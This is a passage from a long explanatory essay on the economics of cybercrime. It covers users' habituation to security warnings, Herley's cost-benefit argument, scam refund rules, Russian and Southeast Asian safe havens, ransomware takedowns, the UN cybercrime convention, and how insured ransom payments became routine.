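That defence is strongest for card fraud, where the companies that set the rules pay for much of the fraud and can see how much there is. It is weaker for personal data. A firm that loses a customer's identity details may pay for a year of credit monitoring, while the customer deals with any fraud that follows. The firm therefore has too little reason to prevent breaches. Breach-notification laws and the SEC's rule give it more reason by making breaches more expensive, but neither compensates the customer.

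Governments never stopped prosecuting cybercriminals, and the Cambridge researchers thought the United States was doing about half of the world's police work against them. But police budgets stayed small while firms' security spending grew, so the charge that governments abandoned enforcement is partly right. A firm can't make up for missing police work by buying more software. Each firm minimises its own costs rather than Becker's total for society, and nobody has shown that the resulting level of cybercrime is close to the efficient one.

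## 2009 to 2026: Users grow tired of warnings and resigned to losses

Individuals can't set a security budget the way a firm can. They decide whether to obey a warning in the second or two before they click, and many click anyway. Commentators often say that people have grown numb, but the word covers three different things:

- *Habituation* is a weaker response to something a person has already seen many times. It happens without any decision.
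- *Security fatigue* is weariness with security decisions, which leads people to avoid them or take the easiest option.
- *Digital resignation* is wanting control over one's data but believing that it cannot be had.

A redesigned warning may help with habituation. It does nothing for someone who thinks companies already have all her data.

### Warnings lose their effect with repetition

Bonnie Anderson, an information systems researcher at Brigham Young University in Utah, has used brain scans to study how people become habituated to warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, which she wrote with Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

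The same group, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed, for example by turning red or jiggling. People's eyes settled on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

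To find out whether people also stopped obeying warnings, the researchers built an Android app store and told students it belonged to someone else. The students had to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including permission to charge the user's credit card and to record sound at any time. The students had passed a quiz on these four, and their instructions included a warning that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

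| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The 102 students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so even a few a day are enough to produce this effect. When the experiment ended, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, but many had stopped acting on it. Three weeks is too short to show where either group would level off, and students doing an assignment may be more careless than people protecting their own money.

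### Too many decisions

The evidence for security fatigue is weaker. NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes a 2016 study by Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues. They concluded that people who face more security decisions than they can manage start to put them off, choose the easiest option or break the rules. Theofanos said that people who once had a single password at work now had to remember 25 or 30. Some participants thought security was their bank's job, and many didn't think they were important enough for anyone to attack. Others asked how they could protect their data when large organisations kept failing to.

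CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber 'security fatigue'* notes that the study drew on 40 interviews and that its participants do not represent the American population. More than half of them described feeling overwhelmed even though the interviewers never asked about fatigue, so the questions probably didn't prompt those answers. But participants described their own habits, which the researchers did not observe. The interviews were also old, as McNeil (2016), in *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, dates them to early 2011, before password managers and fingerprint logins became common.

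NIST recommends giving users fewer security decisions, making the right choice easy and keeping designs consistent. Spam filters already do the first of these.

### Herley: ignoring advice can be rational

Cormac Herley, one of the two Microsoft researchers who criticised surveys of cybercrime losses, thinks users are often right to ignore what experts tell them. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that security advice costs everyone time but helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. Following a piece of advice is worthwhile only if

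C < Δp × H

where C is the effort it takes each user in a year, Δp is how far it lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers.

His main example is advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He uses an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year, and supposes that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the mess. The average user therefore loses

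0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

If checking addresses takes a minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year. That is 164 times as much time as the checks would save if they stopped every phishing attack. Herley values time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, and counts 180 million American adults online. On those figures, victims' clean-up time is worth $96 million a year and the time spent checking is worth $15.9 billion.

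Stolen money makes little difference to this result. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and said that banks refunded nearly all of it. He also knew of no evidence that browser warnings about a website's faulty security certificate had ever saved anybody from harm.

### What Herley's calculation leaves out

The minute a day is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Someone who spent only ten seconds a week checking addresses would still spend almost nine minutes a year on it, four times as long as the average user spends cleaning up after phishing.

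Other gaps matter more. The 0.37% reflects a world where many people already take some care, and phishing might catch more of them if everyone stopped. Certificate warnings may also have done more good than Herley's evidence suggests. He notes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers would rather go without one than risk triggering a warning. If so, the warnings limit what attackers can do, even if no user can point to an attack that a warning stopped. Herley writes that much security advice is beneficial and that he is not encouraging people to ignore it.

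Herley also leaves out harm to third parties. An employee who falls for a phishing message can let an intruder into the whole company, and an infected home computer can send spam to strangers. Economists usually call such harms externalities, but Herley uses the word mainly for the effort and other indirect costs that attacks impose. An average of a few minutes or cents also hides how unevenly the harm falls. People pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back because they can't afford to lose the house, and the same reasoning could justify more caution than Herley's formula allows.

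The harm has grown as well. People reported $16 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, or about $60 per American adult. At Herley's rate, that equals just over four hours of a user's time a year, or about 40 seconds a day. A minute a day spent on all precautions together would still be worth more than the losses it could prevent, but only about one and a half times as much. This comparison is rough, because the total includes business losses and frauds that link-checking would not stop, and leaves out unreported losses.

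Herley's argument explains why people reject burdensome advice better than it explains why they ignore warnings. In the app-store experiment, both groups faced the same forbidden permissions and possible penalty. The look of the warning made a difference of 21 percentage points, though it should hardly have mattered if the students had only been weighing drawbacks against benefits. Some of the decline in both groups could be rational, since students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen.

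People do take precautions that require almost no effort, such as not answering calls from unknown numbers. This fits Herley's advice that security experts drop outdated rules, rank the rest by importance and focus training on the people most at risk.

### Resignation is not consent

Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users by phone for their 2015 report, *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. They found that 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowledge, though marketers had long claimed that people who give up data for discounts consider the trade fair. Yet 43% of respondents said they would let their supermarket collect information about their purchases in exchange for discounts.

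The researchers attribute the gap to resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data's Black Box* (2015) describes how they measured it. More than eight in ten people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and nearly two-thirds had come to accept that they had little control. Nearly six in ten agreed with both statements, and the researchers counted them as resigned.

This is good evidence that many people dislike a situation they put up with, but weaker evidence that resignation makes them hand over data. Of those who accepted the supermarket's offer, 57% were resigned, about the same share as in the whole sample, and Turow and colleagues found no statistical link between being resigned and taking the discounts. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds* therefore goes too far in claiming that most Americans disclose data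 for discounts because they expect marketers to get it anyway. The marketers' explanation, that people believe in trading data for discounts, is no better supported, since only 32% of those who took the deal did, even by the researchers' looser measure.

People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned, so better education might not help. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) call resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. The term "privacy policy" may be one example, since 65% of respondents in the 2015 survey did not know that a site with such a policy may still share their information without permission. It is hard to test whether companies cause resignation, because they may write vague policies just to protect themselves in court.

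Companies can benefit from users' resignation either way. According to Policy & Internet, a journal that published an earlier article by Draper, advertisers and retailers cite the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do as a reason not to regulate. US law mostly favours companies too. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) explain that consent there is usually implicit, so a company that discloses its practices in a privacy policy may generally use people's data unless they opt out. Someone who has given up objecting therefore counts as having agreed.

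The public still wants change. In a 2023 Pew survey, 61% of American adults doubted that anything they did to protect their privacy would make much difference, but 72% wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Surveys like this one are about lawful data collection, so they can't show that people are resigned to crime. Someone who expects advertisers to track her may still expect the police to investigate a theft.

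### Do people get tired of breach notices?

After Yahoo disclosed a huge data breach in December 2016, the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* connected it with the NIST study. But the NIST interviews were about passwords and everyday precautions, and took place before most of the largest breaches.

Studies have found that many people do little after a data breach. Sruti Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) monitored the home computers of 249 volunteers and identified 63 who had accounts with breached companies. Only a third of the 63 changed their password on the affected site, and only 13% within three months of the announcement. In a RAND survey published in 2016, 62% of people offered free credit monitoring accepted it, but only 11% of those who received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company.

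None of these results proves that people have grown tired of notices, because none compares how people respond to their first notice with how they respond to their tenth. Many people may miss the notices entirely. When Peter Mayer and colleagues (2021) showed 413 Americans which breaches had exposed their email addresses, the participants had not known about 74% of those breaches.

Fraud is now an ordinary experience. In a Pew survey from April 2025, 73% of American adults said they had experienced an online scam or attack, such as credit card fraud, and 21% said they had lost money to one.

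### Who pays when a scam succeeds

Herley could treat the victim's financial loss as close to zero because US rules protect people whose money is taken without their authorisation. A customer who reports the theft within two days loses at most $50, even if she was careless. But if a fraudster talks her into sending the money herself, her bank generally owes her nothing.

Older people have the most to lose from this gap. In 2024, Americans over 60 reported losing $4.9 billion, about 30% of all losses reported to the FBI. Younger adults often report losing money too, but they tend to lose less each time. A retired person who loses her savings also has little chance to earn them back.

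Britain moved most of this cost to the banks. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund individuals who are tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

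Refunds could make people more accepting of fraud. By Herley's formula, a customer who expects to get her money back gains less from being careful. A victim who has been repaid also has less reason to demand an investigation, and banks can budget for the losses and pass them on to all their customers. But banks can also block suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts, and they now lose money if they don't. Because the two banks split the refund evenly, this includes the fraudster's bank, which previously had little reason to care about another bank's customer.

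The figures so far reveal little about whether customers have become careless. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported 8% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses. Banks may be stopping the simpler scams while criminals take more from each remaining victim, as phone scammers appear to be doing in the United States.

The British rule also does not require online platforms to contribute to refunds, although UK Finance says that about 70% of cases in 2024 began online, often on social media. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on rules that would make a platform repay banks for refunds to defrauded customers if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

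## 2001 to 2026: Some states shelter cybercriminals, which limits what policing can do

Refund rules determine who bears the loss from a fraud, but they leave the fraudster free to try again. Police usually stop an offender by arresting him, which they can only do in their own country. If he lives abroad, they need his government to extradite or prosecute him. A country that does neither to cybercriminals who attack foreigners is a safe haven. Russia is the best-documented example.

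### Why police can't simply extradite suspects

The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, dates from 2001. Its members must outlaw hacking and computer fraud, preserve electronic evidence when another member asks, and treat these crimes as extraditable. A member may refuse to hand over its own citizen, but it must then pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. The convention binds only its members, which numbered 82 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

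Russia helped to prepare the convention but never signed it. In Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, former Council of Europe official Alexander Seger says that Russian representatives misread one article as infringing their country's sovereignty. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Brazil does not extradite its native-born citizens either, but such a ban creates a haven only if prosecutors at home don't take up the case.

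### Direction, protection and neglect in Russia

Ransomware written by Russian speakers often checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian or another language of the former Soviet Union. Gangs also forbid their affiliates, the freelancers who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, from hitting targets in former Soviet countries. Since May 2024 some gangs have also put China, India, Brazil and other friendly states off limits, according to *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by the US security company Recorded Future. These rules show that criminals expect trouble if they attack Russians, but not that any official has promised to leave them alone otherwise.

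The first report in the series, Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021), examined the unspoken connections between Russian officials and criminals. Such connections can mean that the state directs criminals, that officials protect them, or that nobody bothers to stop them. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

The best evidence that a state has directed cybercriminals is a 2017 US indictment. Prosecutors accused two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of paying and directing criminal hackers in a scheme that included the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada and later pleaded guilty in the United States. Neither officer has stood trial there, so no court has tested the case against them.

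The leaked chats of the ransomware gang Conti are more ambiguous. They are good evidence that the gang had contact with Russia's intelligence services, but weaker evidence that it took orders from them. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its support for the Russian government. Within days someone published tens of thousands of the gang's internal messages. In them, a senior member called "Professor" gives a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and mentions that contacts in the foreign intelligence service want information about COVID-19. Conti also apparently targeted the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB. The members did not expect outsiders to read their messages, but they may have been boasting to one another. Recorded Future calls the evidence of tasking anecdotal, and it can't tell whether a break-in at an American military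 contractor was ordered or was a patriotic gesture.

Evidence that states protect cybercriminals comes largely from sanctions notices. The United States sanctioned Maksim Yakubets in December 2019 as the leader of Evil Corp, a gang that had stolen more than $100 million from bank accounts, and said he had been working for the FSB. In October 2024 Britain added that his father-in-law, a former senior FSB officer, had used his influence to shield the gang after those sanctions. Governments rarely publish the intelligence behind such notices, so outsiders have to take many of the claims on trust.

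It is harder to establish that a state is sheltering criminals when it only fails to punish them. Recorded Future argues that a lack of serious punishment often signals the Kremlin's tolerance or approval, but police everywhere leave crimes alone when they have few staff or no local victims. British police put few resources into fraud, for example, and that isn't usually taken as a sign that the British government approves of it.

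The Cryptex case suggests that Russian police sometimes know about cybercrime without acting on it. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized servers and funds belonging to Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and two related services that had allegedly laundered over a billion dollars. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee said it had detained nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future reasonably infers that investigators had been watching the business for some time, because a case of that size takes longer than a week to prepare.

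Recorded Future's report *Dark Covenant 3.0* concludes that Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. It says the authorities act against money launderers when foreign pressure rises but spare gangs, such as Conti, that are useful to the intelligence services. This is plausible but difficult to test. Recorded Future interprets short detentions as meant to impress foreigners and the absence of arrests as protection, so almost any outcome fits. A simpler rule, that Russia acts when the victims are Russian, also explains some of the arrests. In April 2025 Russian police detained the heads of Aeza, a web hosting company, for allegedly hosting a market that sold drugs to Russians, even though Aeza had also served cybercriminals and a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign.

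### How the REvil cases ended

In January 2022, the FSB raided the homes of 14 suspected members of REvil in Russia's most prominent action against a ransomware gang. REvil's attack on the software company Kaseya six months earlier had affected up to 1,500 businesses. DataBreaches' *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024) says that Russia made the arrests at the request of the United States, after President Biden had urged Vladimir Putin to rein in hackers. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and that spring a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel the two countries used to discuss cybercrime.

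Eight of the suspects faced charges. Their cases ended very differently from that of Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out attacks for REvil and was arrested when he travelled to Poland.

| Defendants | Place and year of arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four suspects | Russia, 2022 | 4.5 to 6 years in prison (October 2024) |
| Four others | Russia, 2022 | Five years, but freed immediately for time served (June 2025) |
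| Vasinskyi | Polish border, 2021 | Almost 14 years in prison and $16 million to repay (United States, May 2024) |

SecurityWeek reported the first prison sentences, and Jones (2025) reported Vasinskyi's. Recorded Future describes the Russian sentences as suspended, but the court reports contradict this. Even the four men who were released had spent more than three years in custody.

The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that those four were convicted of fraud with stolen card data, in a case that did not concern REvil's ransomware attacks. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* adds that most of the victims were American. So Russia did punish people for crimes against foreigners, but only after foreign pressure and only for lesser offences. The breakdown in cooperation may partly explain the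 lesser charges, because Russian prosecutors would have needed American evidence to prove the ransomware attacks.

The consultancy S-RM (2025) reports that in November 2024 Russian police also arrested Mikhail Matveev, whom the FBI wanted for attacks with two other brands of ransomware. Such arrests may frighten criminals even if they lead to little. Leaked chats from another gang, Black Basta, show members wiping shared wallets after Russian police detained someone linked to REvil.

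In Becker's terms, an offender who never leaves Russia faces only a small chance of conviction, so longer American sentences barely change his expected punishment. Even an offender convicted abroad may be released early. In August 2024 the United States released Roman Seleznev, a Russian member of parliament's son who was serving 27 years for card fraud, in a prisoner exchange. Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case, returned to Russia in February 2025.

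### North Korea and the scam compounds

North Korea's own intelligence officers steal for the state. The FBI blamed the country for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A panel of UN experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion, and the money reportedly helped pay for weapons. Foreign police can reach only the helpers. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies.

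The scam compounds of Southeast Asia depend on local protection. Gangs in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run romance and investment frauds from guarded buildings, and many of the people who type the messages are victims too. Traffickers lure them with offers of office work, take their passports and beat those who miss their targets. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that gangs were holding at least 120,000 such workers in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

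In May 2025 the United States sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia in Myanmar, for leasing land to scam compounds and providing security for them. In October 2025 it joined Britain in sanctioning Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors charged the company's chairman, Chen Zhi, with running forced-labour compounds and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. Chen had advised Cambodian prime ministers, but in January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China.

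Crackdowns have had mixed results. Thailand cut electricity to compounds across its border in February 2025, and about 7,000 workers got out. By that autumn, satellite images showed new construction at some of the same sites. Myanmar's army then raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and workers fled into Thailand.

China achieved more in Kokang, a district of Myanmar on its border. Families allied with Myanmar's army ran scam compounds there until late 2023, when rebels attacked the area with China's apparent consent. The local authorities handed suspects over to China, which executed 11 members of one family's organisation in January 2026. The compounds' protectors depended on China and could not hold out once it decided to end the trade, but no country has comparable power over Russia.

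### Taking down servers: LockBit

Police who can't reach a gang's members can still attack its equipment and reputation. On 19 February 2024, British, American and other police took control of the website and servers of LockBit, a gang that rented out its ransomware and kept 20% of each ransom. Trend Micro, a security company that helped in the operation, attributed 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. SC Magazine UK reports that another company, Huntress, put the share at nearly 20%.

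The police published information about LockBit on its own website, including evidence that the gang had not deleted paying victims' data as promised. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States sanctioned and indicted him. Affiliates now had reason to worry about what the police knew about them and whether victims would still trust LockBit's promises.

LockBit had a new website running within a week of the takedown, and Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* noted in mid-2024 that it was still functioning. But Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025) reported that the gang was still struggling to recover nearly a year later, while earlier gangs had often relaunched within a few months.

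In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call LockBit the most prolific ransomware franchise of 2024. The disagreement may come from how attacks are counted. Many counts rely on leak sites, where gangs list victims who haven't paid. British police accused LockBit of padding its new site with old victims and other gangs' attacks. In Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns*, the analyst Allan Liska says that when a gang's attacks seem to fall, its members may just be taking time to set up a new site.

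In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues compiled data on 12,250 victims listed on the leak sites of 134 gangs up to March 2024, and on 29 interventions such as arrests, sanctions and server takedowns. Twelve of the interventions came after the gang had stopped or changed its name. After the other 17, eight gangs carried on, seven stopped and two changed their names. The gangs that carried on typically listed fewer victims than before.

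Meurs and colleagues interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, nine of whom had expected taking down a leak site to be merely symbolic. In the data, takedowns were the intervention most often followed by a gang's closure. But ransomware brands are short-lived. The study cites an average lifespan of 70 days in 2022, so some of the seven gangs might have stopped without police action. Their members could also have joined other gangs, which a count of brands would not show.

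In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues therefore separate an intervention's effect on one gang from its effect on the whole trade. LockBit suffered lasting damage, but other gangs took its place. Recorded Future counted 34 new extortion sites between May and December 2024 and 60 between January and September 2025, an increase from about four a month to almost seven.

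### The UN convention

Russia wanted a different treaty from the Budapest Convention, and in 2019 the UN General Assembly agreed to draft one. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. The United States did not sign, and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

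The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, expected countries to reach that number soon. By mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 78 signatories but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. A Russian prosecutor put the number of signatories at 95 in October, according to the state-owned Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), but this is unconfirmed. Russia had not ratified the convention by August, when Meduza reported that the government planned to send it to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations.

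Russia, North Korea and Cambodia have all signed the convention, so it could eventually cover countries that the Budapest Convention does not. But it would not end safe havens, because, like Budapest, it lets a country refuse to extradite its own citizens if it refers their cases to its own prosecutors. The REvil trials show how little such a referral can achieve. All three states that have ratified the convention have also opted out of the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

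Critics worry more about what the treaty will allow. It obliges members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and some governments punish dissent that severely. Members must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time. Meduza points out that the Budapest Convention requires this as well, and that both treaties let a country refuse to hand over data that would be used for political persecution. But the country that receives the request decides whether to refuse, so this safeguard may not protect a dissident whose host government is friendly with the one pursuing him.

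Some governments already want the treaty to cover more crimes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia has proposed adding extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", plus a catch-all for other harmful online acts. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand argue that nobody should add offences without first showing a gap in existing law. States have also failed to agree on how far campaign groups may take part in treaty meetings.

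### Whether safe havens make cybercrime permanent

Safe havens prolong some criminal careers. The United States indicted Yakubets in 2019, and he still has not faced trial. But cybercrime often persists even where police can reach the offenders, which suggests that havens are not the main reason it continues.

Booters are a good test of what policing can do. For as little as a few dollars a month, these services flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. American, British and Dutch courts have jailed people for running them. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, though with 80% to 90%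 fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, with little effect on the number of attacks.

Some of the operators who came back may live beyond the reach of these police forces. But even when owners are jailed, booters are cheap enough to set up that others can replace them. An earlier British campaign was more cost-effective. Police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning potential customers that booters were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

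English-speaking offenders in Western countries have also carried out serious extortion. In August 2025 an American court sentenced Noah Urban of Florida, a member of a loose network called Scattered Spider, to ten years in prison. A month earlier British police had arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. In September prosecutors charged two British teenagers over an attack on London's transport authority. That month, hackers using a name that combined Scattered Spider's with those of two other groups claimed responsibility for an attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks.

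But local offenders can depend on suppliers sheltered by another state. Marks & Spencer's chairman told Parliament that the ransomware group DragonForce was involved in the attack on his company. A member of a rival gang claims that DragonForce has contacts in the FSB. A rival has a motive to say this whether or not it is true, but if it is, arresting the people who hack British retailers would leave their software supplier free to operate.

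Havens probably make ransomware worse because they let skilled developers stay in business for years, but closing them would not end cybercrime. A gang in Russia still needs payments from victims abroad, and those victims' governments can restrict the payments without Russia's help.

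## 2013 to 2021: Paying ransoms becomes a routine business service

For more than twenty years, ransomware made little money because criminals had no safe way to collect payment. In December 1989 an American biologist, Joseph Popp, posted about 20,000 floppy disks to magazine subscribers and people who had attended an AIDS conference. After a computer had started about 90 times, the program on the disks, now known as the AIDS Trojan, scrambled its file names and demanded $189 by post to an address in Panama. The key that reversed the damage was inside the program, so experts could write a free repair tool. Police soon traced the scheme to Popp, but a British judge found him unfit to stand trial.

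In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described a version of ransomware that nobody could undo by taking the program apart. It used public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The program carried only the locking key, and the criminal kept the other. Criminals were slow to take up the idea, according to *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017). An early strain called GPCode, which circulated from about 2005 to 2010, often had technical flaws, and one researcher said ransomware was "certainly doomed to failure" as a means of mass extortion.

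Bitcoin gave criminals a practical way to collect ransoms. The operators of CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, demanded payment in bitcoin, and the program's success made ransomware widely known. A victim could now pay a stranger abroad within an hour, and no bank could block or reverse the transfer. Police therefore had no equivalent of the three banks that had processed most payments for spam-advertised goods, although victims still had to buy the bitcoin from someone.

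### From fixed prices to negotiated ones

Until about 2016 most gangs charged every victim the same small sum. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that traced about $16 million in ransom payments to 19,750 likely victims, or roughly $800 each. Most victims didn't pay, because they distrusted the criminals and didn't know how to buy cryptocurrency.

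Gangs then turned to large organisations. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) describes how attackers spend days or weeks inside a network before they lock anything. They look for backups to disable first and for financial records that show how much the victim can pay. This takes far more work than mailing out a program, so it makes sense only if the ransom is large, and a large ransom is worth negotiating over.

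The work also became specialised as developers rented their ransomware to affiliates, so a skilled intruder no longer needed to know how to write encryption software. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the developers of the BlackCat strain took a 20% share of ransoms, the same as LockBit. From late 2019 many gangs also copied the victim's data and threatened to publish it, which gave even a company with perfect backups a reason to pay.

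Ransoms rose quickly. Clients of Coveware, an American firm that negotiates with gangs, paid an average of about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018, $36,000 by the middle of 2019 and $1.13 million by the second quarter of 2025. A few huge ransoms can raise an average, and Coveware's clients are not typical of all victims. But a company that tracks payments through the public record of bitcoin transactions also found large totals, about $765 million in each of 2020 and 2021.

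### An insured attack, step by step

By 2019 a company with cyber insurance could hand most of the crisis to professionals. ProPublica's *The Extortion Economy*, an investigation from August of that year, describes much of the process. A typical case went like this:

1. *Hotline.* The victim calls a toll-free number that came with the policy. The insurer has already collected its premium.
2. *Lawyer.* The call goes to a lawyer, who advises on legal duties such as notifying customers and supplies a list of contractors. The lawyer charges for time, and the insurer decides which expenses it will cover.
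3. *Forensic firm.* Investigators work out how the intruders got in, what they took and whether the backups still work. They also bill the victim or its insurer, which often recommended them.
4. *Negotiation firm.* A negotiator contacts the gang, asks it to unlock a few files as proof that it can, and bargains over the price in return for a fee. Discounts of 50% to 90% are reportedly common.
5. *Sanctions check.* The lawyer and negotiator try to establish whether the gang is under sanctions, which is more billable work. In October 2020 the US Treasury warned that a company could face penalties for paying a sanctioned group even if it did not know whom it was paying.
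6. *Cryptocurrency purchase.* The negotiation firm or a broker buys bitcoin and sends it, again for a fee. The gang's developers and the affiliate split the ransom.
7. *Decryption.* The gang supplies a program that unlocks the files. Contractors run it and charge for repairing whatever it fails to restore.
8. *Claim.* The insurer reimburses the ransom, the contractors and some of the lost revenue, up to the policy's limit. The victim pays the deductible, a fixed first portion of the loss.

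Negotiators had experience with many gangs, which earlier victims had lacked. Ryan and colleagues note that negotiators know how reliably each strain's decryption program works and how each gang reacts to a low offer. This knowledge helps clients avoid paying for nothing, but it also helps gangs that keep their word. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simple model that a rational victim pays only if the attacker has a reputation to protect. In the model, a gang with no reputation gains nothing by returning the data, so victims don't expect to get it back and refuse to pay.

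Most gangs did give victims who paid a way to decrypt their files. According to *Ransomware* (2022), a paper on attacks against Windows networks, 98% of companies that paid in the second half of 2019 received a working decryption tool. Among the paying victims that Meurs and colleagues studied, 2.5% never received a key and 6.7% got one that was late, incomplete or at first unusable.

Insurers also profited. In 2018 they paid out about 35 cents in claims for every dollar of American cyber premiums, compared with about 62 cents across all property and casualty insurance. Bret Padres, who ran the investigation firm Crypsis, told ProPublica that the cycle was hard to break "because everyone involved profits", meaning his own firm, the insurers and the attackers.

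### Lake City pays

Lake City, a small city in Florida, shows how ordinary the decision to pay a ransom could become. On 10 June 2019, its staff found that they could not make calls or send emails. They then discovered that a ransomware strain called Ryuk had locked the city's servers. Technicians and a local contractor began recovering deleted backup files, with moderate success. Meanwhile, the city's cyber insurer, Beazley, sent in Coveware to negotiate.

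The attackers asked for 86 bitcoin, then worth about $700,000, and Coveware negotiated them down to 42. Bitcoin rose during the talks, so the final sum was about $460,000, only a third less in dollars. On 24 June the city manager recommended payment. The mayor and council approved it unanimously without asking questions. Nobody told them about the attempt to recover the backups.

Lake City had to pay only the $10,000 deductible. Its policy covered up to $1 million, and Beazley expected a long recovery from backups to cost more than that, so refusing to pay the ransom could have left the city with a large bill. Michael Lee, a city spokesman, said the insurer had in effect made the decision to pay. He accepted that ransoms encourage more attacks, but trusted the insurer's judgment because it would bear most of the cost if attacks continued.

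That argument is only partly right. An insurer that covers a tenth of potential victims bears at most about a tenth of the cost of the later attacks a payment encourages. It can also raise its premiums, and the fear of attacks brings it new customers.

### Why paying makes sense to the victim

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company loses $200,000 for every day its systems are down. It can restore them from backups in ten days, or pay a $500,000 ransom and be running again in four.

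| | Restore from backups | Pay the ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Days of outage | 10 | 4 |
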